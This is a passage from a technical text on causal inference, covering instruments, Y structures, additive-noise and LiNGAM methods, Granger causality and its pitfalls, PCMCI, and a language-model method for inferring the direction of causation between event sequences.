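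The rules can also succeed where intuition fails. Suppose W influences Z, Z influences X and X influences Y, while hidden common causes link W with X and W with Y. No set of recorded variables satisfies the back-door criterion, and the direct arrow from X to Y rules out front-door adjustment. Pearl recalls that he failed to solve this case until Bareinboim suggested trying the do-calculus. The answer is

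P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y, x | z, w) · P(w) / Σ_w P(x | z, w) · P(w).

The left side does not contain z, so the right side must be the same for every value of Z. If it varies with Z, the graph is wrong. Passive data can therefore refute some graphs with hidden variables even when there is no independence to test.

### Instruments and natural experiments

An *instrument* is a variable that shifts the cause, affects the outcome only through the cause, and shares no common cause with the outcome. For example, half the people in a town might live near a new park. Of the people nearby, 60% walk daily and 52% sleep well. Of the people far away, 40% walk daily and 48% sleep well.

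If the park is an instrument and nobody walks less because it is near, it changes the behaviour of only 20% of people. The four-point difference in sleep must come entirely from them, so walking raises their chance of sleeping well by 4/20, or 20 percentage points. This calculation does not require any record of health. It doesn't measure the effect on the 40% who walk wherever they live or the 40% who never walk, which could be different. The graph park → walking → sleep, with a hidden common cause of walking and sleep, therefore does not by itself identify the average effect. To extend the result to the whole town, the investigator must make a further assumption, such as that walking has the same average effect on everyone else.

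The records show whether people near the park walk more, but the other two conditions are harder to check. The park might improve sleep in some other way, such as by reducing traffic noise, or the people who live near parks might differ from others in ways that affect sleep. Comparing incomes and ages on both sides of town helps with recorded differences but not with unrecorded ones. The data can sometimes reveal that a condition fails, although an instrument can pass this check and still be invalid. For example, if sleep differed by 30 points while walking differed by 20, at least one assumption would be false, because the extra walkers could not account for the whole difference.

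Researchers often look for instruments in *natural experiments*, events not arranged for research that assign a cause almost at random. The physician John Snow used one during the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same streets in the south of the city. One had recently moved its intake upstream of London's sewage, while the other still drew from the polluted stretch of the Thames. Over the first seven weeks of the epidemic, Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among the second company's customers and 37 among the first's. His argument depended on neighbours having the same air, streets and incomes whichever company supplied them, which the mixed supply made believable but could not prove.

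A lottery removes this doubt because the draw shares no cause with the outcome. But the draw may still affect the outcome in more than one way. For example, the United States drafted men for the Vietnam War by a lottery of birth dates, and some men with unlucky dates stayed in college to avoid service. The draw therefore affected men's later earnings through education as well as military service.

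Genetic variants can also serve as instruments, in a method called *Mendelian randomization*. Each parent has two copies of almost every gene and passes one on nearly at random, so a variant that makes people drink less alcohol can act as a lifelong, randomly assigned nudge. The first condition is again easy to check, by comparing how much carriers and non-carriers drink.

The other two conditions can fail in ways specific to genes. Inheritance is random among children of the same parents, but across a population a variant may be more common in groups that differ in diet or wealth. Comparing siblings largely removes this problem. A variant may also influence the outcome through another bodily process, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Using many variants helps expose pleiotropy, since valid instruments for the same effect should give similar estimates, but similar estimates could share the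 same bias.

Some populations allow a sharper check on whether a genetic variant affects an outcome only through the suspected cause. A variant of the gene ALDH2, common in East Asia, makes alcohol unpleasant to drink. If it affects blood pressure only through drinking, it should make no difference to women's blood pressure in communities where women hardly drink. A difference there would show that the variant also affects blood pressure in some other way.

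### When nobody knows the graph

All the methods above take some part of the graph from outside the data. If an investigator has only the records, and common causes may be hidden, she can still look for independences and ask which graphs could have produced them, including graphs with any number of hidden variables. A *partial ancestral graph* summarizes the answer. Each end of a link carries one of three marks:

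- A tail at A, on a link between A and B, means that A is a direct or indirect cause of B in every graph that fits.
- An arrowhead at B means that B is not a cause of A in any of them.
- A circle at A means that A causes B in some of them and not in others.

Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012), in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, explain why a collider alone does not establish a cause when common causes may be hidden. Suppose W1 and W2 are independent, and each is linked to X. W1 may cause X, or a hidden variable may influence both, so the link between them has a circle at W1 and an arrowhead at X. The same goes for W2. The investigator learns only that X causes neither W1 nor W2.

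A fourth variable can make it possible to identify a cause. Suppose the independences among W1, W2, X and Z are those implied by the graph W1 → X ← W2 with X → Z, called the *Y structure*. Then W1 and W2 are each independent of Z given X. If Z caused X, or a hidden variable influenced both, X would be a collider on the path from W1 to Z. Conditioning on X would then make W1 and Z dependent, which contradicts the observed independence. So if faithfulness holds, X causes Z and they have no hidden common cause. The effect on Z of setting X is therefore given by P(z | x).

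Passive data can therefore sometimes establish that one thing affects another, and even by how much, when the causal graph is unknown and some common causes are unrecorded. For instance, if living near a park and owning a dog were independent, each predicted walking, and neither was related to sleep among people who walk equally often, we could conclude from the records that walking affects sleep.

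Mani and colleagues prove that a search can find this pattern reliably. The search scores all 543 loop-free graphs on four variables by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. As the sample grows, the Y-shaped graph receives the highest score exactly when the pattern is present. If the park also improved sleep directly, the pattern would be absent and the search would yield no conclusion. They tested the search on simulated data, which cannot show how often real variables form a Y.

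When the time order is known, a single variable can replace both W1 and W2. *Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) considers a variable X that influences no other recorded variable except possibly the outcome Y. If some earlier variable S is related to Y, but unrelated to it once X is held fixed, then X affects Y without hidden confounding. If S is related to X but not to Y, then X has no effect on Y. Both tests may also hold other earlier variables fixed.

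Records can also mislead when they include only certain cases, such as people ill enough to reach a hospital. Two independent causes of admission will be related among the patients, because admission is a collider. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) extends graph recovery to selected samples, assuming that every independence among the selected cases comes from the graph. The original proofs for the Y structure excluded such selection. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) proves that an extended Y structure still establishes an unconfounded cause when selection is present, and even when the graph contains loops.

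As with effects that nearly cancel, the sample may be too small to reveal a hidden common cause. The investigator rules one out if W1 and Z appear independent given X, but the dependence it produces between them can be very weak. Suppose the equations are linear, every variable has variance 1, and W1 has a correlation of 0.2 with X. A hidden common cause that biases the estimated effect of X on Z by 0.05 will then produce a correlation of only about 0.01 between W1 and Z given X. With a few thousand cases, the investigator would probably miss this correlation and conclude that X affects Z without confounding, even if the hidden variable produced the whole association between X and Z.

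## Assumptions about the form of cause and effect

The methods described so far cannot orient the link between two variables considered alone, because linked variables are not independent and there is no third variable to condition on. An investigator can sometimes orient the link by assuming something about the equations, for example that the effect is a linear function of the cause, since the data may fit that assumption in only one direction. Until the end of this section, we assume again that the two variables have no hidden common cause.

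Some restriction of this kind is necessary, because unrestricted equations fit any records in both directions. Let X be minutes of walking and Y a sleep score. Each person's rank is the share of people with the same walking time who have lower sleep scores. The ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every walking time, so they are independent of X, and X and the rank together determine Y. Swapping X and Y gives a model in which sleep produces walking. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) gives this construction. The yes-or-no walking table is harder still, because Models A and B are mirror images and no restriction that treats both variables alike could choose between them.

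### Linear effects

Suppose Y = X + N, where X and the noise N are independent normal (Gaussian) variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so Y has variance 2. Fitting the line in the wrong direction, to predict X from Y, gives a slope of ½ and a residual, X − Y/2, with variance ½. A least-squares residual is always uncorrelated with the predictor, and for jointly normal variables that means independent. The reversed model, X = Y/2 + noise, therefore fits the data as well as the true one. Yet intervening to raise X by one unit raises Y by one unit in the true model and has no effect on Y in the reversed one.

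Now let X and N each be spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead.

1. *Predict Y from X.* The slope is 1 and the residual is N. It is spread evenly between −1 and 1 whatever the value of X, so it is independent of X.
2. *Predict X from Y.* The slope is still ½, because X and N still have equal variances. The residual is X − Y/2.
3. *Look at that residual for particular values of Y.* If Y = 0, X can be anything from −1 to 1, and so can the residual. If Y = 1, X must lie between 0 and 1, which leaves a residual between −0.5 and 0.5. If Y = 1.8, X lies between 0.8 and 1, and the residual is at most 0.1 in size.

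The second residual is uncorrelated with Y, but its spread shrinks as Y moves away from zero, so only the model in which X causes Y has noise independent of the cause.

This works for almost any shape of noise. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) state in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* that a linear model with independent noise is reversible only if the cause and the noise are both normal. This follows from a theorem of Darmois and Skitovich. Y and the backward residual are both weighted sums of the independent variables X and N, and two such sums can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is normal.

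*Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2012) extends the idea to any number of variables, assuming linear effects, no unobserved common causes and noise that is not normally distributed. The model, from 2006, is called LiNGAM, for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. It relies on independent component analysis, a technique that separates mixed signals into their independent sources. Here the signals are the variables and the sources are their individual noise terms, since each variable contains its own noise and the noise of everything upstream of it.

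In the example of working hours, walking, coffee and sleep, independence tests left three possible graphs. If hours influence both walking and coffee, then hours contain one source and walking and coffee contain two each. If walking influences hours and hours influence coffee, then walking contains one source, hours contain two and coffee contains three. Counting the sources therefore identifies the right graph, which gives the right estimate of the effect of walking.

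LiNGAM also does not need to assume faithfulness. In the earlier example of cancelling effects, the alternative graph with an arrow from Z to Y fitted equally well only because the noise was normal. With any non-normal noise, the alternative graph's residual for Y would depend on Z, and only the true graph would fit.

Whether real noise is far enough from normal to identify causal direction is an empirical question. Noise that is the sum of many small independent influences tends towards a normal distribution. Ni (2026) warns in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that nearly normal noise gives little information about direction in a finite sample, even when every assumption holds exactly.

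### Nonlinear effects

In 2009 Patrik Hoyer and co-authors showed that the direction of cause and effect can be identified even when the noise is normal, if the effect is a nonlinear function of the cause. They assumed *additive noise*, Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X. For example, if Y = X² + N, changing X shifts the distribution of Y without altering its shape. But given a large Y, X is near either a positive or a negative value, whereas given a small Y, X is near zero. The shape of X's distribution therefore changes with Y, so X can't be written as a function of Y plus independent noise.

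Exceptions exist but are rare. Let ξ be the logarithm of the cause's probability density. Hoyer's proof, which Peters and colleagues reproduce, shows that a reversed model can fit only if

ξ‴ = ξ″ · G + H,

where f and the distribution of the noise determine G and H. Three constants fix a solution of such an equation. So for a given effect and noise, the causes that allow a reversal belong to a family with at most three adjustable numbers, among infinitely many possible shapes. If the cause and noise are both normal, the only reversible f is a straight line.

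With more than two variables, the direction of a single link can still be unidentifiable. In an example from Peters and colleagues, X₁ influences X₂ and X₃ nonlinearly, while X₂ influences X₃ linearly with normal noise. Neither X₂ nor X₃ is normal overall, but among cases with the same X₁ the link between them is linear and normal, so it can be reversed without changing the joint distribution. A guarantee that the whole graph is identifiable therefore has to restrict the form of each link with other variables held fixed.

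In practice the investigator fits a flexible curve in each direction, measures how strongly the residuals depend on the predictor, and chooses the direction with less dependence. Accurate prediction does not show which direction is correct, as Ni points out, because a backward curve can predict well and still leave dependent residuals. A badly fitted curve in the correct direction can also leave dependent residuals. The assumption can also fail if X affects Y through an unrecorded intermediate variable, because each of the two steps may have additive noise while the overall relation does not.

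### Equal variances and the choice of units

Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann proved in 2014 that even a linear model with normal noise is identified if every noise term has the same variance. If X causes Y with slope b and the noise variance is σ², X has variance σ² and Y has variance (1 + b²)σ², so the variable with the smaller variance is the cause. With more variables, the investigator removes the first cause's contribution to the others and repeats the comparison.

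Whether this assumption holds depends on the units. Recording walking in seconds instead of minutes multiplies its variance by 3,600 and may reverse the inferred causal direction between walking and sleep, although neither has changed. Peters and colleagues accept that the theorem is unsuitable for many applications.

A related but less demanding assumption applies to counts, which have a natural unit. If a count with no causes among the recorded variables follows a Poisson distribution, its variance equals its mean. A count whose rate depends on another variable has a variance above its mean. But Ni notes that a hidden common cause, or the way the counts were collected, can also produce the extra variance.

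Variances also matter when researchers test discovery methods on simulated data, as they often do. If a simulator gives every variable noise of similar size, the variances increase along the arrows. In a chain of three variables with unit effects and unit noise variance, they are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the variables by variance would then recover the causal order. In 2021 Reisach and co-authors found that simulated benchmarks do reveal the order of the variables in this way.

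The leak can help even a method not designed to exploit it. NOTEARS, a program from 2018, searches for the loop-free linear graph that minimizes the total squared residual plus a penalty on the coefficients. For Y = X + N, where X and N have variance 1, the total squared residual is 1 + 1 = 2 in the true direction and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 in the reverse. After both variables are rescaled to variance 1, it is 1.5 in either direction. Good results on simulated data in their original units are therefore weak evidence about real data, where the units are usually a matter of convention.

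### Independence of cause and mechanism

A more general principle may explain why assuming linear equations or additive noise often works. The principle is that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that turns causes into effects carry no information about each other. For example, altitude affects average temperature, but the altitudes of weather stations carry no information about how air cools with height. The reverse description, from temperature to altitude, consists of the distribution of temperatures and the range of altitudes found at each temperature. Both depend on where the stations are and on how air cools, so they will usually be related.

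In the example with uniform noise, the density of Y at a value y is (2 − |y|)/4, which is exactly proportional to the width of the backward residual's range at that value, 2 − |y|. This proportionality follows from adding X and N if X is the cause, but if Y were the cause, it would be a coincidence that its most common values had the noisiest effects.

The principle can apply without any noise. Let X be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and let Y = X². The values of Y cluster near 0, where the curve is flat. Information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) uses this pattern. It averages the logarithm of the slope over the data in each direction and infers that the cause-to-effect direction is the one with the negative average. Here the average is −0.31 from X to Y and +0.31 from Y to X, so IGCI infers that X causes Y.

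In 2010 Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf stated the principle in terms of shortest descriptions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(P) of a distribution P is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. C denotes the cause and E the effect.

1. P(C) and P(E | C) together determine the joint distribution. So do P(E) and P(C | E). Neither pair can have a shorter total description than the joint distribution itself.
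2. If P(C) and P(E | C) have no information in common, describing them together saves nothing, so their total equals the complexity of the joint distribution.
3. Therefore K(P(C)) + K(P(E | C)) ≤ K(P(E)) + K(P(C | E)), up to a constant that does not depend on the distributions.

Someone who knew the joint distribution of two variables and could find shortest descriptions would not need to assume linearity or additive noise. For each direction, she would add the length of the shortest description of the cause's distribution to that of the effect's distribution given the cause, then infer the direction with the smaller total. This would settle the causal direction for many pairs of variables, which independence tests cannot do.

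She would still be relying on a postulate. The inequality is a theorem, but it assumes that cause and mechanism share no information, which is a claim about the world. That claim is false wherever something has adjusted the cause to suit the mechanism. If a factory keeps its ovens near the temperature that gives the best yield, the distribution of temperatures shows where the yield curve peaks. The two directions may also have descriptions of nearly the same length. This happens for a linear effect with normal noise, where each direction needs a mean and a variance for the cause, plus a slope, an intercept and a noise variance. And no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so real methods use substitutes such as additive noise. Mooij and colleagues call their own version of the principle an "empirical assumption" and say that they cannot quantify how likely it is to be right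 in a given case. A later section discusses whether an ideal reasoner should expect the world to have short descriptions.

### Tests on real pairs

If the principle is an empirical assumption, it should be possible to measure how often it holds. Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations, and justified the true direction of each. The pairs came from 37 data sets in meteorology, biology, medicine, economics and other fields. Some data sets supplied several pairs, such as the age of abalones paired with four measures of their weight, so the researchers weighted the pairs to make each data set count equally. They ran 37 variants of the additive-noise and IGCI methods on the 95 pairs in which both variables were single numbers, and required each variant to output a direction for every pair.

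The original additive-noise method was correct 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the other additive-noise variants that performed well on every data set, the best reached 69%, with the same margin. The IGCI methods were erratic. Two of them did no better than guessing after the data were perturbed with noise a billionth the size of their spread. One of the best IGCI variants in effect divided each variable's standard deviation by its range and labeled the variable with the smaller ratio the effect. This worked on the real pairs but not on simulated ones, which suggests that it relied on a feature of that particular collection of real pairs.

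Mooij and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is too small to show that any of the methods beats chance. After allowing for the number of variants, an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 independent pairs to be significant, and the benchmark had the equivalent of 37. They considered collecting more pairs more urgent than developing new methods.

Later scores on the same collection are higher. *Latent Instrumental Variables as Priors in Causal Inference* (2020) reports 83.2% for a method based on the independence of cause and mechanism, and quotes 72% for additive noise. Guessing would rarely score 83%. But the pairs and their answers had been public for years by then, and designers can unintentionally tailor a method to a familiar test. Accuracy on new pairs would be better evidence. The test also covers only part of the problem, since in every pair one variable was known to cause the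 other.

### When neither variable is the cause

Each of these methods replaces an assumption about which arrows exist with an assumption about the form of the equations. The records can refute the new assumption if neither direction leaves independent residuals, but they can never confirm it, because a model without the restriction always fits in the opposite direction. In the uniform example, that model has Y causing X with noise that shrinks as Y moves away from zero.

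Two variables with a hidden common cause can also pass the test. Suppose that air pressure determines the reading of a barometer exactly and affects the strength of a storm through a curve with additive noise. If nobody records the pressure, the reading stands in for it perfectly. The storm's residual is independent of the reading, the reverse fit fails, and the method infers that barometers cause storms. If the two relationships were swapped, the method would infer that storms move barometers. Mooij and colleagues added a common cause to pairs with a real effect and found that some methods still picked the right direction fairly often, but they do not claim that the methods can distinguish a common cause from an effect.

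If both variables are noisy copies of a hidden common cause, neither direction fits exactly, and an investigator who checks both will notice given enough data. But if one copy is nearly exact, treating it as the cause leaves only a weak dependence between it and the residuals, which a modest sample will not reveal. In either case, a method that must choose a direction, as in the benchmark, will name one of the two variables as the cause.

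## Time order and Granger causality

Effects do not come before their causes, so an investigator who knows when each value arose can rule out every arrow that points backwards in time, without assuming anything about the form of the equations. If how much a woman walks on Monday is related to how well she sleeps on Tuesday, the sleep did not cause the walking.

### What time order identifies

A *time series* records one variable at successive times. The *full time graph* of several series has a point for each variable at each time, so Monday's walking and Tuesday's walking are different points. A *summary graph* has one point per series and an arrow from one series to another if any value of the first influences a value of the second. If walking improves the next night's sleep and good sleep encourages walking the next day, the summary graph has a loop, but the full time graph has none because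 each influence runs forwards in time.

Suppose that the records include every common cause and that no variable influences another within the same time step. *Causal Inference on Time Series using Restricted Structural Equation Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) builds on a short argument that the full time graph is then unique. Markov equivalent graphs have the same links, and each link can only point from an earlier value to a later one, so equivalent graphs must also have the same arrows.

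This argument requires faithfulness because the investigator finds the links by looking for independences. *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) gives a second argument that does not. In the model, today's value of Y depends on its direct causes and on noise that is unrelated to anything recorded earlier. Once the investigator knows the direct causes, no other earlier value gives her more information about today's Y. She can therefore start with all earlier values and drop those that add no information about it once the rest are known. The remaining values are the direct causes, provided that every combination of values can occur and that each direct cause makes some difference when the others are held fixed.

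Both arguments fail if a common cause is missing from the records, because the noise in Y may then be related to earlier values of other series.

### Granger's definition

The economist Clive Granger turned this idea into a test in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969), crediting the suggestion to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and let σ²(Y | U) be the error variance of the best prediction of Y from U. X causes Y, in Granger's sense, if

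σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U without X).

In other words, X *Granger-causes* Y if the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond everything else, including Y's own past.

Granger called the use of U the "one completely unreal aspect" of his definition and replaced U with a chosen set D of recorded series. He warned that causality was then relative to D, and that spurious causality could appear if D left out a series that drives both X and Y. In the rest of the paper, he used "causality" to mean "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D".

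In practice, an investigator fits two regressions, one predicting Y from the past of every recorded series and one that leaves out the past of X. An F-test then checks whether including the past of X reduces the squared error more than chance alone would. Under a more general definition, which uses conditional independence instead of error variance, X Granger-causes Y if Y depends on the past of X given the past of all the other series.

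If D contains all common causes and no variable affects another within the same time step, Granger causality coincides with direct causation, under the same mild conditions as before. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) proves a similar result for a single target series. This result does not assume faithfulness, and it allows confounding among the candidate causes.

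Granger's definition does not work for series that are exactly predictable from their own past, and he excluded them. Suppose X copies yesterday's Y and Y copies yesterday's X. Changing either one has a permanent effect on the other, but the past of X cannot improve the prediction of Y, because Y can be predicted perfectly from its own value two days ago.

### A hidden cause with two delays

Let Z be a hidden series of independent random values with variance 1, and let

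X at time t = Z at time t−1, plus noise
Y at time t = Z at time t−2, plus noise,

where each noise term is independent of everything else and has variance 1. X has no influence on Y, but Z reaches X one step earlier than it reaches Y.

1. *Predict Y from its own past.* Past values of Y contain only older values of Z, which are unrelated to the one that matters now. The error variance is the full variance of Y, which is 2.
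2. *Add the past of X.* Yesterday's X contains the same value of Z as today's Y. The best estimate of that value is half of yesterday's X, with an error variance of 0.5. Adding the noise in Y gives 1.5.
3. *Predict X from the past of Y.* Today's X contains yesterday's Z, which will not reach Y until tomorrow. The past of Y does not help, and the error variance stays at 2.

| Error variance | Own past only | Own past and the other series | With the past of Z as well |
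|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Y | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Predicting X | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The test therefore indicates that X causes Y and that Y does not cause X. With 1,000 time steps, the F statistic is about 330, above the 3.9 needed for significance at the 5% level, and it grows with more data. Yet setting X to any value would leave Y unchanged, because X does not appear in the equation for Y.

If all the variables are normal, no other method can do better from these records, because a model in which today's Y is half of yesterday's X plus noise of variance 1.5 produces the same joint distribution. Recording Z would remove the error, because X adds nothing to a prediction that already uses Z's past values.

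Granger gave nearly the same example, in which a hidden series A affects Y and a third series immediately and X one step later. He concluded that A is the cause and that widening the set D would resolve the paradox. He also claimed that neither Y nor the third series would count as a cause of X if all three were recorded without A, but both would by his own definition. If A is also white noise and every variance is 1, dropping either series raises the error variance in predicting X from 1.33 to 1.5, because two noisy copies of A are more informative than one.

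The same pattern seems to occur in food prices. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf analyzed ten years of weekly prices for butter and cheddar, both of which depend on the price of milk. The Granger test indicated that butter prices cause cheese prices. They suggest that milk prices affect cheese prices later than butter prices because cheese takes longer to mature and is stored for longer.

An unrecorded common cause is a bigger problem for causal inference than an unrecorded intermediate step. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) describes recording all common causes as the condition that connects prediction to mechanism, and notes that an unrecorded intermediate does not violate it. If X affects Y only through an unrecorded variable, X is still a cause of Y.

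### Forecasts, slow records and effects within a step

*Anticipation.* Suppose it rains on half of all days at random, and each evening's forecast for the next day is right 90% of the time. Past rain does not help predict tomorrow's rain, but the forecast does, so the forecast Granger-causes the rain. This is a hidden common cause again, since the state of the atmosphere produces both. If the records contained everything the forecasters knew, the forecast would not improve the prediction. Such records are hard to get when the forecasters are people acting on private expectations, such as investors who buy shares before profits rise.

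*Sampling slower than the process.* Suppose rain raises a river one day later, but someone records both only every second day. The rain that raised the river on a recorded day always fell on an unrecorded day. If wet days occur at random, the records show no relation between rain and river. If wet days come in runs, rain on the unrecorded day is a hidden common cause of the rain and the river level on the next recorded day, so the two seem to be related instantaneously. Granger described this effect and suggested that much apparent instantaneous causality in economics would disappear if people recorded the variables more often. Jahn, Karnik and Schulman (2025) note that coarse time resolution can create hidden confounding even when every relevant variable is observed.

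Records can also have different delays. Brain scanners detect activity through blood flow, which may respond later in one region than in another, so an effect can appear in the data before its cause. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf simulated 100 random systems of three series and delayed the record of one final effect by three steps. The linear Granger test's average number of errors in the summary graph rose from 0.38 to 1.73. They also proved that, even with unknown delays, the joint distribution determines the summary graph if faithfulness holds, each series depends on its own past and the summary graph has no loops.

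A Granger test can miss an effect that occurs within one time step. Suppose that walking affects sleep on the same day and that the amount of walking varies at random from day to day. With daily records, yesterday's walking does not help predict tonight's sleep, so the test misses the effect. Adding today's walking to the prediction would show a relation but not its direction, since sleep would help predict walking equally well.

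The graph can sometimes show the direction of a same-day effect. If tonight's sleep depends on both last night's sleep and today's walking, it is a collider between them. Last night's sleep and today's walking are then independent given yesterday's walking, but become dependent given tonight's sleep as well. If sleep influenced walking on the same day instead, tonight's sleep would not be a collider. This method works when every series depends on its own past and the summary graph has no loops. If last night's sleep also affects today's walking, the two are directly linked and the pattern disappears.

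Effects within a single time step can also create false arrows. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf simulated four series, X, W, Y and Z, in which X affects W and W affects Z, both within the same step. The past of X helps predict Z because it carries information about the present value of W, which the Granger test leaves out. The test recovered the correct summary graph in 13 of 100 data sets, each 2,000 steps long.

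### Methods built against these traps

Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf designed their method, TiMINo, to abstain when its assumptions fail. It fits models whose equations are restricted to forms such as linear effects or additive noise, and these models can include effects within a single time step. It checks whether the residuals are independent of the other series. If no model passes, it returns "I do not know". On the four simulated series, it was right 83% of the time, wrong 7% of the time and undecided otherwise.

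They also tested TiMINo on a hidden cause with delays of one and two steps, using non-normal noise and series in which X and Y each depended on their own past. The Granger test found that X causes Y, and when the hidden cause changed slowly, it also found that Y causes X. TiMINo gave no answer in all these tests, and none for butter and cheese. But when the noise was normal and the hidden cause did not depend on its own past, every method they tried gave the wrong answer.

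Independence tests could solve their normal-noise case because X depends on its own past values. In a simpler version, X equals 0.6 times its previous value plus Z and noise, while Y is as before. The value of X two days ago is related to yesterday's X but not to today's Y. As in the previous test that uses a single earlier variable, this rules out an effect of yesterday's X on today's Y, and since Y came later, a hidden variable must influence both. A model in which X affects Y can still fit, with effects of 0.5 after one day and −0.3 after two, but faithfulness excludes it because the two-day effect exactly cancels the effect that passes through yesterday's X.

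PCMCI, which the climate scientist Jakob Runge and co-authors published in 2019, applies independence tests to large collections of series. The Granger test loses power on such collections because it conditions on the past of every series. With 50 series and ten lags, each regression has 500 coefficients, and 50 years of monthly data provide only 600 cases. PCMCI first searches for a small set of likely direct causes of each variable, then tests each possible arrow, conditioning only on the likely causes of the two variables it connects. In simulations it detected more true links than the full regression. But it assumes that the records include all common causes, so it can give the same wrong answer as the Granger test when Z is hidden.

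In 2020 Andreas Gerhardus and Runge introduced LPCMCI, a variant that allows hidden variables and returns a partial ancestral graph. For the original example, in which X has no memory, it should draw a link with an arrowhead at Y and a circle at X, meaning that X may cause Y or the two may share a hidden cause. This answer is correct, but it isn't enough to decide whether to act on X. In Gerhardus and Runge's simulations, LPCMCI found many more of the true links than earlier methods that allow hidden variables, and its advantage grew as each series depended more strongly on its own past.

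Another variant of PCMCI handles causal relations that change over time. *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020) reports that the method assigned about 94% of time steps to the correct regime in most simulated settings. The method did much worse when the regimes differed only in the size of an effect, because many time steps fit both regimes.

The ecologist George Sugihara and co-authors proposed *convergent cross mapping* in 2012 for mostly deterministic systems, such as interacting animal populations. It reverses Granger's reasoning. If rainfall drives the size of a rabbit population, the population's history carries traces of past rainfall, so an investigator should be able to reconstruct the rainfall from it. The investigator finds earlier times when the supposed effect had a similar recent history, uses them to estimate the supposed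 cause, and infers causation if the estimates improve as the record gets longer. Sugihara and co-authors applied the method to sardines and anchovies off California and concluded that the two do not affect each other but that sea temperature affects both.

In 2016 Sarah Cobey and Edward Baskerville tested convergent cross mapping on simulated epidemics of two strains of a disease. The original version of the method inferred interactions between independent strains that rose and fell at similar frequencies. Any two series with the same yearly cycle present this problem, because the season alone is enough to reconstruct one from the other. Stricter criteria removed this error, but the method remained sensitive to random noise and to changes in the underlying dynamics, both of which are hard to measure in natural systems.

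### Language models and pairs of event sequences

All of these methods need many time steps. Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, tried to infer direction from one short pair of sequences, such as the alarms from two network devices during a single outage. They assume that one sequence directly causes the other. A language model pre-trained on text estimates how probable each sequence is, alone and after the other, and the method compares two scores:

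S(X → Y) = −log P(X) − log P(Y | X)
S(Y → X) = −log P(Y) − log P(X | Y).

The method chooses the direction with the lower score. The model might favour some symbols because of how they are used in ordinary text, so the researchers replaced the symbols at random 1,111 times and averaged the scores. They also gave the model each sequence twice in a row to help it pick up patterns in short sequences.

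In the synthetic tests, a random machine generated X and a second one converted it symbol by symbol into Y. With Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, the method chose the right direction 92% of the time on average. Accuracy ranged from 79% for the shortest sequences to 99% for those of 128 to 166 symbols. Asking language models directly for the direction gave the right answer about 50% of the time, even with a model of 70 billion parameters.

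The real data were 49 pairs of measurements, such as processor load and network traffic, from four computer systems where the direct effects were known. The researchers divided each series into three levels and treated each change of level as an event. They compared the method with the Granger test, TiMINo and VARLiNGAM (a version of LiNGAM for time series), which all used the original numbers.

| System | Pairs | Language model | Granger | VARLiNGAM | TiMINo |
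|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm ingestion | 9 | 61% | 56% | 45% | 55% |
| Antivirus activity | 16 | 78% | 49% | 57% | 57% |
| Message handling | 10 | 73% | 34% | 44% | 39% |
| Web activity | 14 | 70% | 56% | 36% | 50% |

Overall, the method was right on about 35 of the 49 pairs, when guessing would give 24 or 25. This evidence is weaker than it looks because pairs from the same system share series; the ten message-handling pairs, for example, come from only seven. The paper's text also gives slightly different figures from its table, including 56% for storm ingestion, which would be no better than the Granger test. When another method returned no direction, the researchers assigned one at random, so abstaining scored no better than guessing.

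It is unclear why the scores should differ. By the product rule, P(X) · P(Y | X) and P(Y) · P(X | Y) both equal the probability of the pair, so a predictor with consistent probabilities would always give a tie. The method works only because the language model's estimates are inconsistent in a way that tends to favour the true direction, so a better predictor might be worse at finding that direction. The method resembles the principle that cause and mechanism share no information, but that principle compares descriptions of distributions, not the probabilities of two particular sequences.

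Because the scores ignore when events happened, the method avoids some errors that come from relying on time order. It does not treat a forecast as a cause of rain just because the forecast came first, a recording delay does not reverse the inferred direction, and the direction of an effect within one time step is no harder to infer than that of a later one. Slow sampling still misses events, and dividing a series into three levels loses more information. Ignoring time also discards valid evidence, since an event that happened after an outage cannot have caused the outage.

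Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the method always chooses one of the two directions and cannot distinguish direct causation from confounding by a hidden common cause or from independence.

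## Invariance across environments

Most of the methods so far assume that the system works the same way throughout the records. Records collected under different conditions can narrow down the causal structure further. Suppose people walk less in a rainy town than in a dry one. If walking affects sleep, an extra mile should change sleep by about the same amount in both towns, because rain changes how much people walk but not how walking affects sleep. If the two are related only because sleep affects walking, or because something else affects both, the relation will usually differ between the towns.

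Invariance across environments applies the autonomy assumption from the first section to causal discovery. An *environment* is a setting, period or population in which some mechanisms differ from those elsewhere. Y depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, provided that nothing changes Y's own equation. An investigator can therefore look for relations that stay the same across environments and use them to infer Y's causes. The investigator doesn't have to create the differences between environments, so ordinary variation between places and times can partly substitute for an experiment.

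### Three variables and two environments

Let X influence Y, and Y influence Z:

Y = X + noise
Z = Y + noise.

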